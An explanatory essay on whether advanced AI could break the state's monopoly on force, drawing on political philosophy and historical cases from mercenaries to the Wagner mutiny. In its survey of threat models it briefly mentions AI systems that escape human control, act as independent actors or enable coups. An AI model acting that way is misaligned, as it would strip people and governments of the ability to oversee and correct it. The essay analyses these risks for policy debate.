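# Government, Advanced AI and the State's Monopoly on Force

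## The claim and the terms it uses

A modern state claims to be the only body in its territory that may use physical force or authorise others to use it. Where the claim succeeds, political scientists speak of a monopoly on force, or a monopoly on violence. In the past few years AI developers, security analysts and politicians have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could break this monopoly, or could expose people to attacks from which the monopoly no longer shields them, and that governments should therefore take some control of the technology. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

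1. Protecting people from large-scale violence is a core function of government.
2. That protection requires a monopoly on force.
3. Advanced AI threatens the protection, or the monopoly, or both.
4. Governments should therefore take powers over AI before the harm occurs.

Premise 1 gives protection priority over other public services. Without that priority, a government could trade some protection away for faster growth. Premise 2 adds that the duty to protect requires power, because a government cannot protect anyone from an attacker it cannot overcome. Philosophers have defended both ideas since at least Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. Premise 3 is a forecast about a technology, so evidence can count for or against it. Premise 4 is really the conclusion, and it follows from the other three only if a government can act early, on incomplete knowledge, without doing more damage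 than it prevents.

A person can accept that protection is government's core job and still reject the claims based on that premise. Allies might protect a country whose own forces are weak, AI might strengthen police and armies as much as it strengthens their opponents, or the danger might be real but the early laws useless.

The "or" in premise 3 covers two separate kinds of failure. The state could keep its monopoly on force but fail to protect its people, for example if a terrorist killed a million of them with an engineered virus while the army remained stronger than any rival at home. The state could also lose its monopoly without anyone being harmed. If a company owned weapons that the army could not beat, the government would govern only with the company's permission, even if the company never used them.

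### Who argues this about AI

Premise 1 is widely accepted. Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* grants the state a "legitimate, often existential, interest in protecting its population". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that any new powers would bind. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), Britain's Minister for AI, described protection as a duty: "Our first responsibility is to keep our country safe." Neither treats protection as the only thing that matters, and Amodei immediately warns that a state with too much power becomes a tyranny.

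The economics blogger Noah Smith states premise 2 most plainly. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, written in 2026 during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, he argues that no state can do its basic work, or even survive, without "a monopoly on the use of force". A state that a private militia could defeat, he reasons, can no longer make laws, defend the country or keep the public safe. He extends the point to AI by comparing it to nuclear weapons. American law lets a citizen own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. Someone with one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military, but could destroy a city, and the military could not prevent it. Smith concludes that if frontier AI becomes that powerful, as many people in the industry expect, a company that insists on full control of it is in effect asking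 for a private nuclear weapon.

Smith comes closer than most to stating the whole argument, but his conclusion is partly a prediction about how states behave. He writes that no one can reasonably expect a state to let such a rival emerge. Premise 4, however, is about what states ought to do, which often differs from what they can be expected to do.

Security analysts have done much of the work on premise 3. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain "inescapably a matter of national security", and they divide the threat into rival states, rogue actors and AI systems that escape control. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a longer list on behalf of RAND, a research institute:

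- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that it settles a war in its first strike;
- a broader shift in the balance between militaries;
- a "malicious mentor" that talks non-experts through making dangerous weapons;
- an AI with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs;
- instability that comes from the race itself.

Both lists concern foreign states, terrorists and machines. Neither includes a domestic company that grows more powerful than the state, or the state's own government, although Hendrycks and colleagues do mention that AI surveillance might sustain an unshakable totalitarian regime. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, gives the domestic case more attention. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), he writes that whoever controls the first superintelligence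 may gain enough power to suppress every competitor, inside one country or across borders, which would be "a major threat to states' sovereignty".

People who agree on the other premises disagree about premise 4. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model that outside testers find too dangerous, within four named areas of risk. Bengio asks for "substantial visibility and control". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reproduced a 2026 statement in which signatories, including leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ask the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear strategy, is doubtful. After a week of talks with officials and executives, he concluded in *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024) that no one knows how likely the gravest risks are. He also concluded that no one knows what to do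 about them, which weakens premise 4.

Amodei concedes much of this about the recent past. He writes that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024, ahead of the evidence, would probably have created pointless duties while missing the real sources of danger, so Anthropic asked only for disclosure. He began to call for binding rules once the cybersecurity capabilities of the 2026 models were clear. A government that accepts premise 4 has the same timing problem, because it must act in time to prevent the harm but may not know what the harm is if it acts too early.

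### Weber's definition of the state

The modern wording of "monopoly on force" comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in Munich in January 1919, he defined the state as a community of people that, inside a particular territory, successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Each part of this definition restricts the claim.

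*Territory* limits the monopoly to the state's own borders. France does not claim to decide who may use force in Brazil, so a state can hold a complete monopoly at home and still face equally strong or stronger states abroad. *Physical force* is narrower than power. A company that decides what millions of people read, or whether they have jobs, is powerful without using force in Weber's sense, though some cyberattacks are hard to classify. By *legitimate*, Weber means that people regard the state as the sole source of the right to use violence, whether or not that violence is just. Criminals in every country use violence without that right.

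The definition also requires the claim to succeed. A government in exile may claim the monopoly and still have no state. AI bears most directly on this part of the definition because it could change whether anyone has to obey a state, even though the state can still claim whatever it claimed before.

Other people and institutions, such as bodyguards or a householder fighting off a burglar, may use force to the extent that the state permits it. Private force is compatible with the monopoly as long as the state could withdraw its permission and enforce the withdrawal. A firm that runs armed drones under a government contract, for example, is within the monopoly only while the government is able to end the contract.

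Weber supports premise 1 less than the frequent quotation of his definition might suggest. In the same lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*, he denied that sociologists can define the state by its ends. They can define it only by the means peculiar to it, which is force, even though force is neither its normal nor its only means. A state that held the monopoly and massacred its own people would still fit his definition. The further claim that the monopoly's purpose is protection needs its own defence.

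### Kinds of AI and the people who hold it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions differ slightly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) requires parity in all cognitive areas. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd) requires it across a wide variety of tasks and adds that the threshold may be unknowable. Under the stricter definition, a system that planned military campaigns better than any general staff would not count as AGI if it were worse than people at, say, comic writing, so for questions about force, a system's particular abilities matter more than whether it qualifies as AGI.

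Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Bengio reports estimates that the step from AGI to superintelligence could take from a few months to a few years. He describes this happening through AI that does AI research. Once a developer has trained such a system, the computers used for training can run it as the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers, who then build the next system. Such a period of very fast progress is called an intelligence explosion.

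In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes a more concrete system, which he calls "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct laboratories and robots through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei asks his reader to imagine advising a head of state on the day that 50 million such minds appear in one place. He thinks a competent official would report "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". His argument depends heavily on the number of copies and their speed. States have always had to recruit, pay and persuade the skilled people on whom their strength depends, and a data centre full of experts would free its owner from much of that.

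A frontier AI company develops the most capable models of its time. The word "frontier" implies breadth as well as strength. OpenAI, in a paper on international security, applies it to systems that plan, reason and coordinate, but not to narrow tools such as image recognition. A company can keep a model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, on its own computers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable computers can then run or alter the model. A government can order a company to cut off access, but it cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have copied, many of them abroad. Narayan cites the open distribution of increasingly capable models as a reason Britain cannot deal with AI alone.

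A non-state actor is a person, group or company that is not part of a government. The term awkwardly puts a terrorist cell and Google in the same class, but by Weber's definition both need the state's permission to use force. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the term "rogue actors", which only partly overlaps with this class because it includes small pariah states as well as terrorists.

### Risks at the level of national security

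A national-security-level risk is a risk of harm so large, or so damaging to the state's ability to govern, that policing, insurance and lawsuits cannot deal with it. These are enough for most of the harm that technology does. Police find the culprit, insurers pay, courts award damages, and the prospect of being punished or sued keeps most people careful. Whether a risk qualifies as national-security-level depends on how many people it would harm, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether the government could still make and enforce laws afterwards. A risk need not be extreme on every count, so a bloodless coup can qualify even though it kills no one.

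Smith's essay in Noahpinion describes a hypothetical case that clearly qualifies. An angry teenager gets an AI agent to design a pandemic virus and have a laboratory post him a sample. The virus could kill millions, and no one could undo its release. A lawsuit against the teenager would recover nothing, and the threat of prison would not have stopped him, because he wanted civilisation to end.

In late 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. The government ordered an urgent investigation and reviews of its defences, and promised to pass a bill with tougher security rules for essential services. The attack was serious, but the state went on governing and had ordinary means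 of response. The boundary is one of degree, since a hundred such attacks at once, on power, water and banks, could overwhelm those means.

### AI in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the major AI companies and carry out long tasks as agents, with little supervision. They find weaknesses in important software so quickly that developers need AI to repair them in time. Amodei takes one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, as proof that AI has become a tool of national strategic consequence. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Liam Byrne (2026), the British Prime Minister says that authorities received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Prime Minister also read out a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next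 models". Private companies control the strongest AI systems, whereas governments, in Allison's account, invented and owned nuclear weapons and kept the knowledge of how to build them under the strictest control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* (2026). Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees a second race between two superpowers alongside the one among companies.

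From this position, AI could endanger protection or the monopoly in four ways. Individuals and small groups could gain means of mass harm that only states used to have. A frontier AI company could pull so far ahead that the army and police either depend on its systems or cannot defeat them. An AI system that no human commands could act against people. A head of state or a few officials could seize power by using AI in place of the many people whose cooperation they would once have needed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats this as possible even in established democracies.

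## What would count as a state losing its monopoly on force

"Monopoly on force" can describe three conditions, and a state may lose one while keeping the others. People who warn that AI will break the monopoly often do not say which condition they mean.

*Authority* is the sole right to decide who may use force in the territory. A state has authority when most people accept that only the state can permit the use of force, and when it can usually punish those who use force without permission. Of the three, authority is the closest to Weber's definition. *Superiority* is the ability to defeat any rival in the territory. *Independence* means that no supplier can disable the state's forces, for instance by withdrawing soldiers, ammunition, satellite links or software.

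Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), a history of private violence, makes a related distinction between deciding on the use of force and owning the means. With a modern army, the state does both. A privateer was a privately owned warship that a government licensed to attack enemy trade in wartime, so the government made the decision but did not own the ship. A pirate owned his ship and decided for himself how to use it. A government that licensed a privateer kept all its authority, but the owner could withdraw his ship at any time.

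### Where states have lost one and kept the others

The number of private weapons in a country is a poor measure of the state's monopoly on force, in any sense of the term. The United States has kept its monopoly even though civilians there own close to 400 million guns by common estimates, far more than the armed forces and police have, and private security firms employ more than a million guards. Legislatures and courts decide who may carry a weapon and when a guard may use one. Gun owners have no common command and few weapons that would work against aircraft and armoured vehicles, and the army does not need their guns.

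Ukraine lost some of its independence to Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian army came to depend on Starlink for communications and for controlling drones, and by that October the country had about 20,000 terminals. In September 2022 Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend the service to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk, a businessman abroad, refused to provide something the operation needed. Ukraine lost only independence, because no one disputed its right to order the attack and no domestic rival had become stronger than its army.

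It is less clear who could ultimately cut off access. In the comments on Smith's Noahpinion essay, one reader accused Musk of conducting foreign policy, and another replied that he was complying with American rules on weapons exports. These are only opinions, but if the second is right, Ukraine depended partly on Washington, as it did for much of its ammunition. A supplier that answers to an allied government poses a different risk from one that answers to nobody.

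Few states have ever been fully independent of outside military suppliers. Britain used 18,000 mercenaries in the American War of Independence, by Thomson's count. When Catherine the Great refused to rent it another 20,000 troops, it tried to hire a brigade of Scots in Dutch service. Many others sold troops too, including the ruler of Hesse-Cassel, who lived by renting out his army. Britain could therefore look elsewhere after a refusal, whereas Ukraine had no other supplier that could replace Starlink.

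The Wagner mutiny of June 2023 also grew out of dependence, but it went further. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a restaurateur with Kremlin catering contracts, founded the Wagner Group, a mercenary company, in 2014. It became one of Moscow's most capable forces in Ukraine, and Prigozhin said he had recruited 50,000 convicts (ABC News, *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin*). The Russian government had denied any link with Wagner, but after the mutiny Vladimir Putin admitted that the state had financed the group entirely, paying it 86.26 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in the year to May 2023 (The Moscow Times, *Putin Reveals Russia Paid $1Bln to Wagner Group in Past Year*, 2023). In July he added that Russia had no law on private military organisations, so legally Wagner "simply doesn't exist" (Feinberg, *Putin says Wagner Group has no legal basis*).

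Thomson traces denials of this kind to the early seventeenth century, when advisers told James I that he could claim the gains if a colonising venture in Virginia succeeded and call it "but the attempt of private gentlemen" if it failed.

In 2023 the Russian Defence Ministry tried to end the ambiguity about Wagner's status by ordering its men to sign contracts with the regular military. On 23 and 24 June, Wagner forces seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft and killing more than a dozen pilots. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the march within hours under an amnesty brokered by the president of Belarus.

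Russia lost its authority over Wagner for about a day, when the group decided on its own to use force against the state and the state bargained with it. It is unclear whether Russia also lost its superiority in force. The amnesty suggests that Putin either doubted he could win quickly or wanted to avoid the damage a fight would cause. But Wagner depended on the state for money and ammunition, and Prigozhin had complained for months that the army was withholding shells, so the group probably could not have fought for long. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later (the Kremlin denies involvement), and what remains of Wagner in Ukraine now fights under state control. Other rulers have fared worse with hired armies. The Grand Catalan Company, a force of some 6,500 mercenaries hired by the duke of Athens, turned on him in 1311 and set up its own duchy, which lasted 63 years.

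Drug cartels challenge the state's authority more directly. In parts of Mexico they tax businesses, settle disputes and decide who may carry a gun, so the state's sole right to permit force exists there mainly in law. On 17 October 2019, soldiers in Culiacán detained Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the Sinaloa cartel's imprisoned leader. Gunmen blocked the roads and attacked troops, and within hours the government ordered his release to avoid further deaths. The army captured him again in January 2023, in an operation that killed 29 people, and Mexico later extradited him to the United States.

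A state has superior force only if it can defeat a rival without more harm than its government will accept. By that standard, Mexico lost its superiority over the cartel for an afternoon in Culiacán in 2019, when it gave way despite having the stronger army. The army was still independent of the cartel, but local police on cartel payrolls were not, because the cartel could bribe them not to act.

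The East India Company, a London trading company founded in 1600, operated on a much larger scale than any cartel. Its three armies in India grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to about 155,000 in 1805, according to the reference article *Indian Army*. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* puts their strength in the early nineteenth century as high as 250,000, larger than the armies of many countries.

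These armies affected the Mughal Empire and Britain differently. The Mughal Empire had clearly lost its superiority by 1764, when around 7,000 Company troops beat nearly 40,000 opponents at Buxar. The emperor's authority survived the defeat as a formality, and in 1765 the Company still obtained his grant of the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Britain kept its authority because the Company made war under a royal charter, although the Company fought the French in India between 1748 and 1756 while Britain and France were at peace in Europe. The Company didn't threaten British superiority at home because its soldiers were thousands of miles away.

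Britain did lose its independence from the Company in India. In 1761 the French settlement of Pondichéry fell, largely to the King's forces, whose officers refused to hand it over to the Company. Thomson recounts that the government gave in after the Company threatened to withhold the troops' subsistence. Parliament first intervened in the government of India in 1773, and the legal history *Government of India* describes the Company as sharing sovereignty "in diminishing proportions with the Crown" from then on. The UK Parliament's *Government of India Act* did not transfer the Company's territories to the Queen until 1858, after a mutiny by the Company's Indian soldiers. Recovering control therefore took 85 years from Parliament's first intervention, even though the Company needed government bail-outs. The state had been slow to interfere with a profitable business whose imports, through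 customs duties, at one time supplied a tenth of the state's revenue.

### How recent the monopoly is

Thomson's history can also count against the whole argument. In the six centuries before 1900, she writes, non-state violence dominated the international system. In the eighteenth century, mercenaries made up half of the Prussian army and a third of the French army. In the War of 1812, 517 American privateers captured 1,300 ships. The Dutch East India Company told its government in 1644 that it could sell its conquests to anyone it liked, even the King of Spain, who was at war with the Dutch. If states survived for so long without a monopoly, losing it might be a return to normal, and Smith's claim that no state can survive without one looks false.

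Most of Thomson's evidence, however, concerns force used abroad, and the change came earlier inside Europe's borders. Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) describes how the Tudors broke up the private armed bands of English nobles and razed their fortresses, and how Richelieu, Louis XIII's chief minister, began the same work in France in the 1620s. By the later eighteenth century, most European monarchs had armies far stronger than any other in their territory. Superiority at home is therefore more than two hundred years old in much of Europe, while full authority over what private citizens do with weapons abroad dates from about 1900, and independence has never been general.

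Thomson also explains why governments gave up private force. Privateering produced pirates. Mercenaries threatened to drag their home countries into other people's wars. Chartered companies fought one another and sometimes their own side. In 1741, for example, a Hudson's Bay Company official fired across the bows of two Royal Navy ships that had come to spend the winter at his fort. In 1856 seven powers declared privateering abolished, and by March 1858, 42 of the 46 other states they invited had joined them. The monopoly was the unplanned result of governments dealing with one nuisance at a time, usually because other governments complained. Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, distrusts even this account, and wants historians to study private violence through its links with state-building and political economy rather than as a stage on the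 way to monopoly.

This history weakens premise 2 but does not refute it. States can evidently function while private bodies own much of the force, provided the state is stronger at home and can withdraw the permission it gave. States get into trouble when they can neither defeat a private force nor recall it. Eighteenth-century governments also had more room for error than future governments may have, because a privateer could ruin merchants or sack a port but could not kill millions of people.

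### States as protection rackets

Tilly raises a different difficulty by comparing states to organised crime. He defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. He argues that many governments fit this definition because the dangers they protect their citizens from are imaginary or result from the governments' own activities. He illustrates this with a model from the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince needs 50 million pounds to hold off enemies and keep his subjects in line, but collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose, the extra 25 million is tribute. In this model, a government that its citizens really owned would keep the tribute low, while a self-interested monarch would make it as high as he could.

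None of this refutes premise 1, which is about what governments ought to do. Kings who disarmed their rivals out of greed may still have left people safer. Lane also gives some support to premise 2, since he held that competition in producing violence generally raises its cost. But Tilly undermines any assumption that a body with superior force will use it to protect people.

In his account, rulers protected their subjects largely because they needed them for taxes, soldiers and loans. When people resisted these demands, rulers conceded rights, courts and assemblies. Many newer states got their armies ready-made from foreign patrons and never had to make those bargains, and their armed forces came to overshadow every other organisation in the country. A state's independence from its suppliers is therefore good for its population only up to a point, because the population is one of those suppliers.

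Tilly's definition can also be used to test premise 4. When a government seeks powers over AI, citizens can ask whether the danger is real, and whether that government is adding to it by racing to build the systems it warns about.

### Violence that people can avoid

Even if states behave much like rackets, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives a reason to prefer one racket to several. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long campaigned for a halt to the development of superintelligence, accepts the libertarian observation that all taxation ultimately rests on the threat of violence. But he thinks most people rightly see a difference between a tax collector and a bandit, because people in a well-run state can predict lawful violence and avoid it. They know that if they pay their taxes, the state won't shoot them.

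A working monopoly makes this possible because violence then comes from "a short list of knowable sources". An ordinary person can learn the rules of a city, a county and a country, but not those of every armed stranger. Yudkowsky uses this point to defend a state-enforced international ban on superintelligence and to reject attacks on AI companies by individuals.

On this view the monopoly has some value even when the laws are unjust. Yudkowsky mentions a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest for little in return, but who can obey the law and stay alive. This partly answers Tilly, but only if the single source of violence follows its own rules. In the Soviet Union in 1937 and 1938, the state had almost no armed rivals, yet obedience did not reliably save anyone. Yudkowsky limits his claim to high-functioning states for much the same reason.

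The benefit of a monopoly on force also depends more on the state's authority over who may use force than on its superior strength. If an invincible army let every militia shoot whomever it liked, people couldn't predict who might attack them. AI could produce a similar situation without creating any rival to the state. If thousands of people could each launch an untraceable attack, the government might be as strong as ever, but nobody would know whom to avoid.

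### Catastrophic attacks

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers killed 2,977 people in the United States. The government failed to protect them, but it kept its monopoly in all three senses. Al-Qaeda gained no authority that Americans recognised, held no American territory and supplied nothing that the armed forces needed. The government closed the national airspace within hours and began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October. Later that month it enacted the Patriot Act, which widened its surveillance powers, so it had more control over its own population after the attack than before.

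The fighting in Culiacán in 2019 killed far fewer people, yet the government backed down. To judge whether a state has lost its monopoly on force, it is more useful to ask whether an armed group has changed what the government dares to order in its own territory than to count deaths.

A single attack could still end a state's monopoly. It might kill so many officials, soldiers and police that nobody could enforce the law. Or the attackers might survive, still able to strike again, and use that threat to bargain with the government. Smith's hypothetical citizen with one nuclear bomb would have this leverage, because the army could defeat him but might not dare to arrest him. An engineered virus stored in a freezer would give a small group similar leverage if the government believed that the group had it and would release it.

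### Signs that AI has eroded the monopoly

A state's loss of authority would show in what it leaves unpunished. A company's AI agents might break into suspected hackers' computers without a warrant, and no prosecutor would act. Drones might use force to guard private sites under the owner's own rules, without any legislature's approval. Firms might pay a private operator to protect them from AI-driven attacks and stop calling the police. Governments might also start to disclaim responsibility for AI agents that attack other countries from their territory, as James I's advisers recommended he do for colonists. An increase in licensed security robots would be no more a sign of lost authority than an increase in licensed guards.

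Superiority is harder to observe, because only a fight fully tests it. The clearest sign would be another case like Culiacán, with officials dropping a lawful arrest, seizure or shutdown order because of what the target's AI systems could do in response. Another sign would be an attacker whom the police have identified but cannot stop. Governments can also test their superiority in advance by giving their own testers the AI systems that private groups can obtain and seeing whether the testers can beat the state's defences. A state that doesn't run such exercises could lose its superiority without knowing it, and its potential rival might not know either.

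Independence is the easiest to measure. A government could estimate how many days the army, the police and the intelligence services would keep working if one AI supplier cut them off. Much depends on where the model runs. As a reader pointed out on Noahpinion, a developer can change the instructions to a model in its own data centre at any time without the customer's knowledge. If the customer runs its own copy, the developer has to supply an altered version, which testing might expose. The number of alternative suppliers and the time needed to switch also matter. If commanders begin to plan only the operations that a supplier is likely to approve, the state has already lost its independence, even if the supplier has never refused anything.

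## Why protection from violence is called a core function of government

Weber defined the state by the means it uses, and in Tilly's account, rulers protected people mostly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Neither explains why a government *ought* to protect anyone. The classic reasons come from English and Scottish writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, two of whom began by asking what people would lack without a government.

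### Hobbes, Locke and Adam Smith

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, starts from the fact that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with help from others, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. People attack one another for gain, for safety and for reputation, and the search for safety makes even peaceful people dangerous. A farmer who suspects that his neighbour might attack has good reason to strike first, and the neighbour, knowing this, has reason to do the same. Hobbes calls the result a war of every man against every man, which lasts for as long as people know that fighting may break out, even when nobody is fighting. During that time, few people will plant or build what somebody else may take.

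Hobbes argues that promises alone don't keep people safe, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His solution is for everyone to hand their strength to one man or one assembly, which then defends them from foreigners and from each other. He adds that no fixed number of people makes a group safe, since the force it needs depends on the enemy it fears. A government that is strong enough may therefore become too weak if its opponents find better weapons.

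Locke, in *Second Treatise on Government*, thinks people without a government could still recognise a natural law against harming one another, and that each of them would have the right to punish offenders. But victims would judge their own cases and punish too harshly, while taking too little interest in wrongs done to others. They would lack a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out a just sentence, of which superior force supplies only the last.

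Locke then uses this argument against the absolute rulers Hobbes was willing to accept. He argues that a king with unlimited power judges his own cases and has a multitude to enforce his decisions, which leaves his subjects worse off than in the state of nature, and no rational person would agree to that. Locke therefore lets government use force only under standing laws and for the public good. He also holds that a ruler who neglects his duties until nobody can enforce the laws has in effect dissolved the government.

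In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith calls defence against other societies the first duty of the sovereign, and protecting each member of society from injustice by the others the second. The order alone doesn't prove that defence outranks everything else, but Smith writes elsewhere that defence is much more important than opulence, to justify shipping laws that he thought were bad for trade. This is close to the priority stated in premise 1.

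Smith writes that civil government, so far as it exists to secure property, defends the rich against the poor. He also notes that the price of weapons affects who can provide protection. Muskets and cannon cost far more than bows and catapults, so firearms gave rich countries an advantage over poor ones. He concludes that firearms, though they seemed so harmful, had helped civilisation to last. By the same reasoning, a technology that made great force cheap would help attackers who could not afford expensive weapons.

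### Why people do not simply buy protection

Adam Smith says that a private citizen who spent most of his time on military training in peacetime would become good at it but would not serve his own interest. Only the state can make the training in his interest. Economists now explain this with the idea of a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it.

Suppose that raiders threaten a valley of 100 households. A guard would cost $60,000 a year and save each household $1,000. Split equally, the cost is $600 per household, so the guard is worth hiring. But if one household refuses to pay, the other 99 can still hire the guard for $606 each, and the household that refused gets the same protection for free. Every household has this reason to refuse. Once more than 40 do, the guard costs each of the rest more than $1,000, so they stop paying too and the valley has no guard.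 A tax solves this problem by requiring every household to pay.

Much protection, such as a lock or a bodyguard, mainly helps the person who pays for it, and markets supply plenty of it. But an army that deters an invasion protects everyone in the country, and so do inspectors who stop someone from releasing a virus. Protection against the largest dangers is usually the hardest to sell to individual households.

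### Nozick's route from anarchy to a state

The free-rider problem is a reason to make people pay for protection. It doesn't follow that only one body may use force, which is what premise 2 requires. The best-known attempt to derive the monopoly is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick believed that individuals have strong rights, including a right to defend themselves, so he took seriously the anarchist charge that every state violates them. He tried to show that a state could arise from anarchy without violating anyone's rights:

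1. People form groups to defend one another. This is inconvenient, because everybody is always on call and the group doesn't know whom to support when two members quarrel.
2. Entrepreneurs start to sell protection instead, and several agencies operate in the same area.
3. Clients of different agencies quarrel, and their agencies disagree about who is right. If the agencies fight and one of them always wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins close to its own base, clients move or switch until a border forms. If the two are evenly matched, they tire of expensive battles and agree to obey a common court.
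4. Whichever of these happens, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of judgement and enforcement, usually run by a dominant protective agency.
5. The dominant agency forbids the remaining independents to punish its clients by methods it considers too risky. It now has a monopoly on force but protects only its customers. Nozick calls this an ultraminimal state.
6. The ban leaves the independents unable to defend themselves against the agency's clients, so the agency owes them compensation, which it pays by protecting them too. It has become a minimal state.

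Step 4 depends on the relative strength of protection agencies. The second-best agency is of little use in a dispute with clients of the best one, whereas the second-best phone still makes calls, so customers keep moving to the strongest agency. Step 6 gives independents protection without a subscription, which could encourage free riding. The Fraser Institute's *The Minimal State* (2023) explains Nozick's answer that most people would still rather subscribe, because the free protection covers only disputes with the agency's paying clients.

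A monopoly on force therefore isn't enough for Nozick. He needs a separate moral argument, about compensation, to reach a state that protects everyone.

### The anarchist replies

Anarchists reject Nozick's derivation of the state. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a book chapter published in Mises Daily, the economist Murray Rothbard argues that protection agencies would rarely fight, because fighting is expensive and drives clients away. They would agree on arbitrators in advance, and these agreements would not make them a single system any more than all the farmers in a country make up one food monopoly. Rothbard counts more than 23,000 professional arbitrators in the United States. He also points to the medieval fairs of Champagne, where courts run by merchants, nobles and the Church competed for business, and to Ireland, where he says rival jurists and protection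 agencies coexisted for a thousand years. He adds that real states began in conquest. Nozick can partly avoid this objection, because he claims only that a state *could* arise justly. A recent article in the same libertarian tradition, *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), goes further and argues that the attempt fails at every step.

In Cato Unbound (2013), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that private protection agencies would refuse to cover clients who started fights or rejected arbitration, because an agency that accepted such people would face much higher costs and lose its other customers.

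These replies are persuasive when the agencies are about equally strong. If one agency expects to win quickly and with few losses, it may well profit from war, since it can take over the loser's customers. Rothbard's examples also had more help from rulers than he acknowledges. The counts of Champagne guaranteed the safety of the fairs, and American courts enforce arbitrators' awards. Nozick observes that people use the state's courts because only the state can enforce a judgement against someone who rejects it.

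The market model, in which people hire private agencies to protect them, is weakest against catastrophes. An agency can drop a client who picks fights, but that would not stop a virus the client had engineered.

Rothbard's objection to preventive force, however, is directly relevant to premise 4. He permits force only against someone who has committed an open act of aggression. If fear of a risk is enough to justify force, he asks, why not lock up all the young men of any group with a high crime rate, or bring back Prohibition? He sees no stopping point before totalitarianism. Read strictly, though, his rule would also protect a man who was building a nuclear bomb in his garage and hadn't yet threatened anyone. If he then detonated it, the rule would allow force against him too late to save his victims.

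Huemer proposes a better limit on government power. He accepts that coercion is sometimes necessary to prevent a disaster, but only the minimum that will prevent it. He argues that a danger of all-out violence might justify police and courts, but not wage controls or arts funding. Under his test, a government could restrict AI help with making biological weapons, but the danger of such weapons would not give it general power over what AI systems may say.

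### Homicide, Somalia and killings by governments

If the monopoly on force protects people, violence should have fallen as states acquired it. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 estimates of European homicide rates before the age of national statistics, from more than ninety publications, and added modern national figures. The averages fell enormously:

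| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

The early figures come from incomplete court records and rough guesses at town populations, and estimates for the same century often differ by a factor of ten. Some historians object to calculating medieval rates at all. But poor records alone are unlikely to explain a fall to about a thirtieth of the peak. Better medicine can't explain most of it either, since doctors saved few wounded people before the late nineteenth century.

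The German sociologist Norbert Elias proposed an explanation in the 1930s, before anyone had these numbers. He argued that as kings took control of violence, warrior nobles became courtiers, while trade made people depend on more and more strangers. Those who could control their tempers did better, and self-control gradually became normal.

Eisner takes the theory seriously but doubts that state coercion caused most of the fall in homicide. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which had no strong central power. Italian cities had as many as one police officer for every 145 inhabitants, yet Italy's homicide rate in the early nineteenth century was about 18 per 100,000, compared with 2 in England. In colonial New England, the rate dropped from over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637 to between seven and nine in the following decades. The historian Randolph Roth, whose work Eisner draws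 on, found that sudden declines there coincided with feelings of solidarity among the colonists rather than with stronger courts or better policing. Eisner concludes that trust in a legitimate state fits the decline better than fear of a strong one.

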